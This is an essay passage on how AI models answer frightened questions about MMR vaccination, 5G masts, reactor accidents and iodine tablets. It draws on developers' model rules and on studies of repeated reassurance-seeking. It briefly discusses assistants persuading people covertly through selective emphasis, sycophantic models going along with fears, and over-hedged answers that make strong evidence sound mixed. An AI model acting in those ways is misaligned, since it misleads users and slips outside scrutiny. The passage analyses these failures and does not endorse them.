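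The case for promoting official advice is best for the MMR vaccine, where the evidence is strong and the benefit is large. As a general policy, promotion depends on the agencies being right. An assistant that promoted official advice in late 2009 would have promoted Pandemrix, and in the United States it would now have to choose which agency to follow. Promotion makes even less sense for the nuclear plant, because radiation agencies can say what dose is acceptable but have no special authority on whether a town should want a reactor. An assistant that argued for the reactor would be promoting someone's energy policy.

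Supporting the user works well for the resident, because the objection goes to a public hearing where the company and the neighbours can answer it. It works badly for the parent, partly because a letter claiming that MMR causes autism would spread a falsehood. The case for respecting autonomy is also strongest when people decide about their own bodies, but here a child who has no say would bear the consequences.

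Informing is the best default, as long as the assistant doesn't use it as an excuse to be vague. Relevant information includes the fact that nearly all paediatric bodies recommend MMR, and a direct answer if a parent asks, "What would you do?" Once the parent has decided against the vaccine, the assistant can explain the exemption rules and help write a truthful letter. It shouldn't invent a medical reason or repeat the same argument before helping.

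### The people a vaccine protects

Vaccination also affects people outside the conversation. Someone with measles would infect roughly 15 others if nobody were immune. An outbreak dies out when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, which requires more than 14 people in every 15 to be immune, or about 93%. Babies too young for the vaccine and children with severe immune deficiencies depend on the immunity of others. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, so refusing that vaccine endangers only the unvaccinated child.

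The parent's letter alone would make almost no difference to measles vaccination coverage, but an assistant may get the same request from thousands of parents. Sunstein similarly argues that a person can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but a government regulating on behalf of 200 million people should expect 400 cases. Likewise, a company can't treat its policy on refusal letters as a private matter between the assistant and each parent.

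This is a good reason for an assistant to mention the risk to other children even when the parent asks only about one child. It does not justify hiding the vaccine's known side effects, which parents would find out about anyway.

### Why persuasion by an assistant is different

Doctors, campaigners and relatives try to persuade parents all the time, and few people think that wrong. One difference with an assistant is that its conversations are private. Critics can read a health ministry's leaflet and complain about it, but they can't see what an assistant told a parent. Doctors also give advice in private, but they can lose their licences, and their colleagues may see the same patients.

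An assistant can also tailor its arguments to the person. In experiments so far, tailoring did little to make arguments more persuasive, but the models had only the information participants had just given them. An assistant with access to months of conversations could have much more information about what frightens someone.

Scale also matters, because a few sentences in one company's rules can change how an assistant talks about vaccines to everyone who uses it. This is true although OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues against AI whose control is "concentrated in the hands of a few".

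Scale also changes the pattern of errors. Suppose 1,000 doctors each have a 2% chance of misremembering which patients should not have a live vaccine. About 20 of them will be wrong, and the other 980 can correct them. If the same patients all rely on one model with a 2% chance of the same mistake, there is a 2% chance that they all get bad advice. The average number of errors is the same, but the model's errors arrive all at once, like the deaths in the town, and a reasonable person might prefer to avoid that. A company can correct a model for every user within days if someone notices the mistake, though private conversations make mistakes harder to notice.

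These differences are a stronger objection to hidden persuasion than to open persuasion. If an assistant openly recommends a vaccine and gives its reasons, a parent can check them or ask someone else. Sunstein suggests that a government trying to calm fear of a tiny risk may do better to change the subject, or to stress the benefits of taking the risk, than to talk about probability. For instance, President Bush encouraged Americans to fly after September 11 by presenting it as patriotic. An assistant that used these techniques would leave the user calmer but no better informed, and nobody else would know it had used them.

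### What developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version told the model never to steer users "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether by hiding facts or by selective emphasis. It also banned white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on a partner asks whether she will ever forgive him, and OpenAI marks "I'm sure she'll forgive you" as a violation because the model lied to reduce anxiety. Telling a frightened tenant that scientists have proved phone masts harmless would also break the ban on white lies.

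OpenAI told models to rely on the best-supported evidence for factual questions and to avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists. That covers the question of whether the MMR vaccine causes autism. Elsewhere, models were to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidence. But a view's acceptance can differ from the strength of its evidence, as it has on the CDC's autism page, and OpenAI didn't specify in that passage which should count for more.

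OpenAI's 2025 rules on persuasion were harder to reconcile. A model could explain that a theory had no evidence behind it but should not "try to persuade the user". Yet OpenAI allowed most persuasion on request, such as when a user writes, "Taxes are bad. Change my mind." An assistant could therefore give a one-sided case against vaccine fears to a parent who asked for one, but not to a parent who only sounded frightened. The first version of the rules, from 2024, had a simpler default, "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*.

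Businesses that build on OpenAI's models could also change the default. In one of the 2025 examples, a developer instructs the model to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI accepted that the user might not know this. By the same rule, a health charity could build a chatbot that argues for vaccination and a campaign group could build one that argues against it, though OpenAI noted that some deliberate deception breaks its usage policies. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI told its models not to let outside customisation introduce biases that would stop users forming informed opinions.

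Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives scale as a reason for restraint. Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence, even where official bodies take a different position. This is clearer guidance for handling the CDC's page than an instruction to use reliable sources.

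OpenAI has since revised its Model Spec. In August 2026 it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters for questions such as "Why is the government hiding a link between vaccines and autism?" On 29 October it reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

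Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". This favours informing over promoting. Minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. These values conflict over the parent's letter. Faithfulness to intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation of its approach, favours writing it, while harm minimisation and care require considering the child and the babies at the nursery.

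In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. One difficult case is a parent who has heard the evidence, still refuses MMR, and wants a truthful letter saying so.

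## What does a good answer to a frightened question look like?

An assistant that aims to inform people still has to decide what to put first, which numbers to give and how much doubt to mention. The parent with a clinic appointment next week is the easiest case, because the evidence on MMR and autism is strong. A good answer might be:

> No, there is strong evidence that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism. In a study of about 657,000 Danish children, doctors diagnosed autism no more often in those who had the vaccine than in those who hadn't. No study can rule out a tiny effect, but this one suggests at most about 1 extra case per 5,000 children, and probably none. The CDC changed its web page on this in 2025, but not because of new evidence about MMR. The vaccine can cause a seizure from fever, in fewer than 1 dose in 1,000, which is frightening but rarely does lasting harm. Skipping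 the vaccine is risky too, because measles kills 1 to 3 of every 1,000 people who catch it, and people are much more likely to catch it during an outbreak. I'd change my answer if other large studies found more autism in vaccinated children. The clinic should know before the appointment if your child has a weak immune system, because MMR contains weakened live viruses. Have you read or noticed something in particular?

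The first sentence answers the question. Johnson and Gaissmaier found that models often don't do this. The Danish study comes next because corrections seem to work better when they include the facts.

The third sentence puts a number on "not ruled out" because people trust a numerical range more than a vague doubt. If the parent asks how firm the limit is, the assistant should say that a hidden bias in the study could raise it to about 1 in 1,000. Mentioning the CDC is a judgement that no experiment has tested, but a parent who has seen the page might think the assistant was hiding it if the answer left it out.

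The answer mentions the seizures because the parent will read about them in the leaflet. The measles sentence resembles "Doing nothing isn't choosing zero risk", which Ross reports ChatGPT wrote in the University of Pennsylvania's informal test in October 2026. ChatGPT also suggested a "regret test", which involves imagining a child who becomes seriously ill after missing the vaccine. That was a fair reply because the testers had asked for help persuading a relative. A parent who asked a factual question should get the number without the imagined illness, especially since a mother's story about measles made parents in Nyhan's study more likely to expect serious side effects from the vaccine.

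Telling the parent what would change the conclusion prepares them for later news. The sentence about the immune system leaves a medical exception for the clinic to assess, because models make more mistakes about such exceptions than about myths. The closing question comes from motivational interviewing, which researchers have mostly tested with human interviewers.

A falsely reassuring answer would be "Don't worry, vaccines are completely safe and have nothing to do with autism." No vaccine is completely safe, and researchers have studied some vaccines, such as DTaP, less thoroughly than MMR. If the child then had a fever seizure after a vaccination, the parent would have good reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

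An over-hedged answer would be "This is a personal decision. Many studies have found no link, but some people feel more research is needed, so please talk to your doctor." Each part is defensible, but together they make strong evidence sound mixed, and the parent would arrive at the clinic knowing nothing new.

### Why the verdict comes first

Frightened people may stop reading at any point, so one way to order the sentences in an answer is to check whether stopping after any of them would mislead the reader. "No, there is strong evidence that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism" is accurate by itself. "No study can rule out a tiny effect" is also accurate, but it would mislead a parent who read nothing else. The answer therefore has to give the verdict and the size of the risk before the unknowns, so that readers can tell how much the remaining doubt matters.

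| Step | Support for including it |
|---|---|
| Direct verdict | Partly tested: corrections that give reasons reduce false beliefs |
| Size in absolute terms | Tested, though mostly with descriptions of treatments |
| What is unknown | Tested: a numerical range costs little trust |
| What would change the verdict | Partly tested, in experiments with imaginary vaccines and officials |
| What the person can do | Mostly inferred; practical details may have helped in the Chinese school trial |

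The recommended order is an inference, because these experiments compared messages with different content, not the same sentences rearranged. Researchers could test it cheaply by giving people the parent's answer with the doubts first or last and asking how likely they think the harm is.

### A headache and a new mast

Suppose someone writes that they have had headaches since a phone company put up a 5G mast nearby, and asks whether the mast is the cause. A good answer might be:

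> The mast is very unlikely to be the cause, but your headaches are real and worth looking into. If they ease when you leave home, or if other people there have them too, it's safest to go outside and call the gas emergency line, because a faulty boiler can leak carbon monoxide. In dozens of experiments, people who felt ill near phones or masts didn't know whether a signal was on, and their symptoms didn't reliably follow it. Expecting a signal to hurt can bring on a real headache. Most of these experiments were short and predate 5G, so they can't show what happens over years. I'd think again if your headaches came and went with the signal when you couldn't know whether it was on. You could ask the company when it switched the mast on, because if your headaches started earlier, something else set them off. It's worth seeing a doctor if they keep coming back, and a headache that is sudden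 and severe or comes with confusion, weakness or trouble speaking needs urgent help.

The verdict is softer than a flat "no" because the evidence is weaker than for MMR. It also acknowledges the pain, which was real in the blinded trials too. The carbon monoxide warning is standard safety advice, unrelated to research on masts. It comes second, out of the usual order, because it is urgent. Someone whose headaches get worse at home and better elsewhere could easily blame a mast when the cause is the boiler.

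Nobody has established that the signals cause headaches, so the answer cites the blinded experiments instead of an absolute risk. The sentence about expectation is based on the nocebo experiments. They did not show that explaining the effect makes the symptoms go away, and some people will hear the explanation as an accusation.

The answer then admits what short trials can't show and describes a home version of a blinded trial that could change the verdict. The question about the switch-on date relies on simple logic, since the mast can't have caused headaches that began before it was switched on. Headaches that began afterwards could still be a coincidence or the effect of worry. The question is still worth asking because many of the masts that British arsonists burned in 2020 did not carry 5G. The last sentence gives reasons for seeing a doctor, so it isn't a blanket disclaimer.

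The answer "5G is harmless, so this is probably just anxiety" would be falsely reassuring. It overstates what the trials show about long exposure, and someone who believed it might not check for a leaking boiler or see a doctor. It also repeats the message that Japanese newspapers took from the HPV committee's findings, that the girls' symptoms were all in their heads.

An over-hedged answer might be "Radiofrequency fields are possibly carcinogenic, and some people near masts report headaches, dizziness and poor sleep. More research is needed, so you may want to keep your distance." The cancer classification is irrelevant to headaches. The list of symptoms gives the person new ones to watch for, and the advice to keep away can suggest that the danger is real.

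### An hour after a reactor accident

Someone 80 kilometres from a nuclear plant has just read that it had an accident an hour ago, and asks whether they are safe. The usual order is wrong here, because the person may need to act before anyone can give a reliable verdict. A good answer might be:

> Do what your local emergency officials tell you, even if it differs from what I say. If you haven't heard from them, go indoors, shut the windows, and check the radio or their official website. Don't drive away or take iodine tablets unless they tell you to. Wash your hands before you eat, and avoid garden vegetables, wild mushrooms, rainwater and fresh milk from grazing animals. At 80 kilometres you're well outside the area that officials would normally evacuate first, but nobody can yet say how much radiation will escape or where the wind will take it. Keep checking, because the advice could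 change within hours. If you tell me which town you're in, I'll look for the official page.

The reason for starting with local officials is partly a matter of timing. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, published a model response to severe reactor accidents in 2013. In it, the plant's shift supervisor declares an emergency within 15 minutes and notifies officials within 30, and the officials start warning the public within 45. If the plan works, instructions already exist by the time this person asks. The IAEA's default actions also depend on distance:

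| Zone reaches to about | Default action for people inside it |
|---|---|
| 3–5 km | Take iodine and leave as soon as it is safe to do so |
| 15–30 km | Take iodine and stay indoors, then leave if a severe release still threatens |
| 50–100 km | Avoid swallowing contamination, for example by washing hands before eating |
| 100–300 km | Stop consuming non-essential local produce, wild food, rainwater and milk from grazing animals |

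A person at 80 kilometres is inside the last zone and possibly the third, which explains the sentence about hands and food. Milk was the main danger for families around Chernobyl, many of whom lived further away than this. The advice to stay indoors comes from the CDC's *Potassium Iodide (KI)*, where the general rule for radiation emergencies is to get inside, stay inside and stay tuned. The IAEA does not give that advice by default at this distance. Staying in for a few hours is a small inconvenience, so following the stricter rule is reasonable until officials give their own.

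Telling people not to drive away protects them from the kind of harm that the rushed evacuations around Fukushima caused. It also keeps roads clear for people closer to the plant. The IAEA lists unsafe evacuations among harmful public reactions to past emergencies, along with unjustified abortions and swallowing antiseptic iodine.

"You're 80 kilometres away, so you're safe" would be false reassurance. According to the IAEA, the plant's operators can't predict the timing or size of most severe releases, and dangerous hot spots can form 50 to 100 kilometres away. An over-hedged answer would be "The effects depend on many factors, including wind and distance. Some people choose to leave or take iodine, so consider your options carefully." That would leave a frightened person to choose between two actions that could hurt them.

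Deferring to officials can leave an assistant with no advice to pass on, since Soviet officials said nothing in public for almost three days after Chernobyl. If local authorities are silent, an assistant should give the IAEA's default actions and look for advice from neighbouring countries. If it can't search for current information, it should say so at once.

### When iodine tablets help and when they harm

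The thyroid gland absorbs iodine to make hormones and can't distinguish the radioactive form from the ordinary one. A tablet of ordinary iodine fills the gland so that little of the radioactive kind can enter. It does nothing for other organs or against other radioactive substances. The WHO guidelines of 2017 set out how much the timing matters:

| When the person takes the tablet | Likely result |
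|---|---|
| From 24 hours before exposure to 2 hours after it starts | Best protection |
| Up to 8 hours after exposure starts | Still reasonable |
| More than 24 hours after exposure starts | Possibly more harm than good, because the tablet keeps radioactive iodine in the gland for longer |

The right time to take a potassium iodide tablet depends on when the radioactive iodine reaches the person, not when the accident happens. One dose protects for about 24 hours, according to the CDC. If someone 80 kilometres away takes their only tablet in the first hour and the release comes two days later, they will have no protection when they need it. This is plausible because the releases at Chernobyl and Fukushima lasted for days to weeks.

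Children, teenagers, and pregnant or breastfeeding women benefit most from potassium iodide. Side effects are rare at the right dose, but they include allergic reactions and thyroid problems. Newborns should not have repeated doses, and taking far too much can kill. Table salt contains too little iodine to help, and the CDC warns that dietary supplements may not work and can cause harm.

The WHO rates the evidence for iodine tablets as "very low" quality, because none of the four studies it reviewed tested them directly against thyroid disease after a nuclear accident. But researchers have firmly established that ordinary iodine blocks the radioactive kind, so the doubt is mainly about how much illness the tablets prevent. The WHO also warns against false reassurance, since a tablet is no substitute for shelter, evacuation or safe food.

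National rules differ too. In the United States, officials normally recommend iodine tablets only for people up to age 40 and for pregnant or breastfeeding women. Germany's radiation protection commission, the SSK (2018), sets the limit at 45, because an older person's thyroid is more likely to react badly to the iodine and less likely to develop cancer from the radiation. A 43-year-old could get opposite advice in the two countries. The rules also change. Ireland revised its national nuclear plan in July 2026, as The Irish Times reported in *No more sheltering or iodine tablets* (2026). A model trained on the old plan could confidently recommend something the government has dropped.

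### Official messages and language models in an emergency

The IAEA recommends that a single official spokesperson brief the media, and that officials explain the health risk in plain language and say clearly when people are safe and don't need to do anything. Its 2020 safety guide on public communication calls for timely, truthful and consistent information, and for officials to correct rumours. An assistant that writes its own advice for each user makes consistency harder, so it should quote the official instructions first and keep its explanation separate. It also shouldn't forecast where fallout will go, since the IAEA considers even specialist computer models too uncertain to guide urgent decisions.

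Assistants could still be useful, because official material is often hard to use. Ito and colleagues had earlier found only 49% of Japanese pamphlets on nuclear emergencies easy to act on. An assistant could turn such a pamphlet into a few steps for someone with a baby or a relative in a wheelchair. However, the chatbots the team tested in 2024 were no better than the pamphlets at telling people what to do.

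*Exploring the role of large language models in radiation emergency response* (2024) describes simulated conversations between ChatGPT and the kinds of people who might need it in an emergency. To reduce errors and misinformation, it recommends specialised models guided by experts and trained on radiation safety protocols and past accidents. Such a model would probably explain iodine tablets better than a general one, but its training would not cover which roads are open tonight, or that Ireland changed its plan last month. In the first hours, a live connection to official instructions would matter more than specialised training. The simulations were also too preliminary to show how frightened people would use the answers.

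### The tenth identical question

A good answer may calm a frightened parent for an evening, and then the parent asks again. Clinicians see this pattern in health anxiety, in which people keep fearing serious illness despite medical reassurance, and in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people try to relieve intrusive fears by checking or asking for certainty. Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, explain how reassurance can keep such fears going. Each answer brings relief, which makes the person more likely to ask again. The answer also ends the doubt before the person can learn that they can bear it and that the feared event doesn't happen.

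In the main treatment for OCD, patients face a fear without seeking reassurance. When relatives keep answering the same question, symptoms often get worse and treatment tends to work less well. Relatives eventually get tired or refuse, but an assistant will answer at any hour, and people can rephrase the question until the reply feels certain enough. A sycophantic model might also go along with the fear. Zaboski and colleagues stress that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI interferes with what patients learn from facing a fear. Their argument is strongest for OCD, so applying it to an ordinary worried parent is an extrapolation.

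Other recent work shows that people use chatbots for reassurance, but it doesn't show how this affects them. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI* (2025), ChatGPT users described asking for help with worry, panic attacks and OCD. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026), patients seeking psychotherapy at a German university clinic reported repeatedly asking chatbots whether their symptoms could mean a serious illness. One asked what swollen lymph nodes feel like and whether it could be cancer. These patients were already looking for treatment, so their reports can't show how common the habit is among other users.

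A 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students*, found that students who depended more on chatbots were also more anxious. The students answered only once, so the anxiety may have come before the dependence. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* (2026) concludes that there is no direct evidence that chatbots cause cyberchondria, which is anxiety that grows with online health searches. But it notes that models can answer the same question differently each time. A small difference between answers could give someone seeking certainty a reason to ask again.

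Suppose the child has now had the MMR vaccine, and the parent asks for the tenth time in a week whether it will cause autism. An assistant might reply:

> There is still strong evidence that MMR doesn't cause autism. You've asked me this nine times since Monday, and the relief doesn't seem to last. Has anything changed, such as something you've read or noticed in your child? If not, I'd rather not go through the studies again, because repeated reassurance can keep a worry going. Could you leave the question until tomorrow evening and see what happens to the worry? If it's taking over your days, a doctor or therapist can help, and I can help you write down what to tell them.

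The reply repeats the verdict once, in nearly the same words, so that the parent has no new wording to analyse. A therapist might refuse to repeat it at all, but as part of a plan the patient has agreed to. An assistant has no such agreement and can't diagnose anyone, and a flat refusal could look like evasion. The suggested delay adapts a technique Zaboski and colleagues propose for patients who turn to AI for reassurance. They have not tested it, and nobody has shown that it works when a chatbot suggests it.

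Asking what has changed matters because some repeated questions are sensible. Zaboski and colleagues suggest looking at how people know when to stop, since people with a task stop when it is finished, while those seeking reassurance stop when the answer feels right. Before the appointment, the parent had a decision to make, and a second or third question might only have meant that the first answer was unclear. In a nuclear emergency, the correct advice may change every hour, so people should keep asking. If the Finnish parent had asked ten times about a teenager who kept falling asleep, the persistent symptom would have been a reason to see a doctor, not to stop asking.

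People who recognise the habit can also instruct an assistant in advance to decline repeated requests for reassurance. Zaboski and colleagues warn that models follow such instructions imperfectly, and that testing whether the block still works can become a compulsion too. The parent can also ask a tenth time in a new chat and get a fresh answer, unless the assistant stores earlier conversations. Storing them creates a record of the parent's fears.
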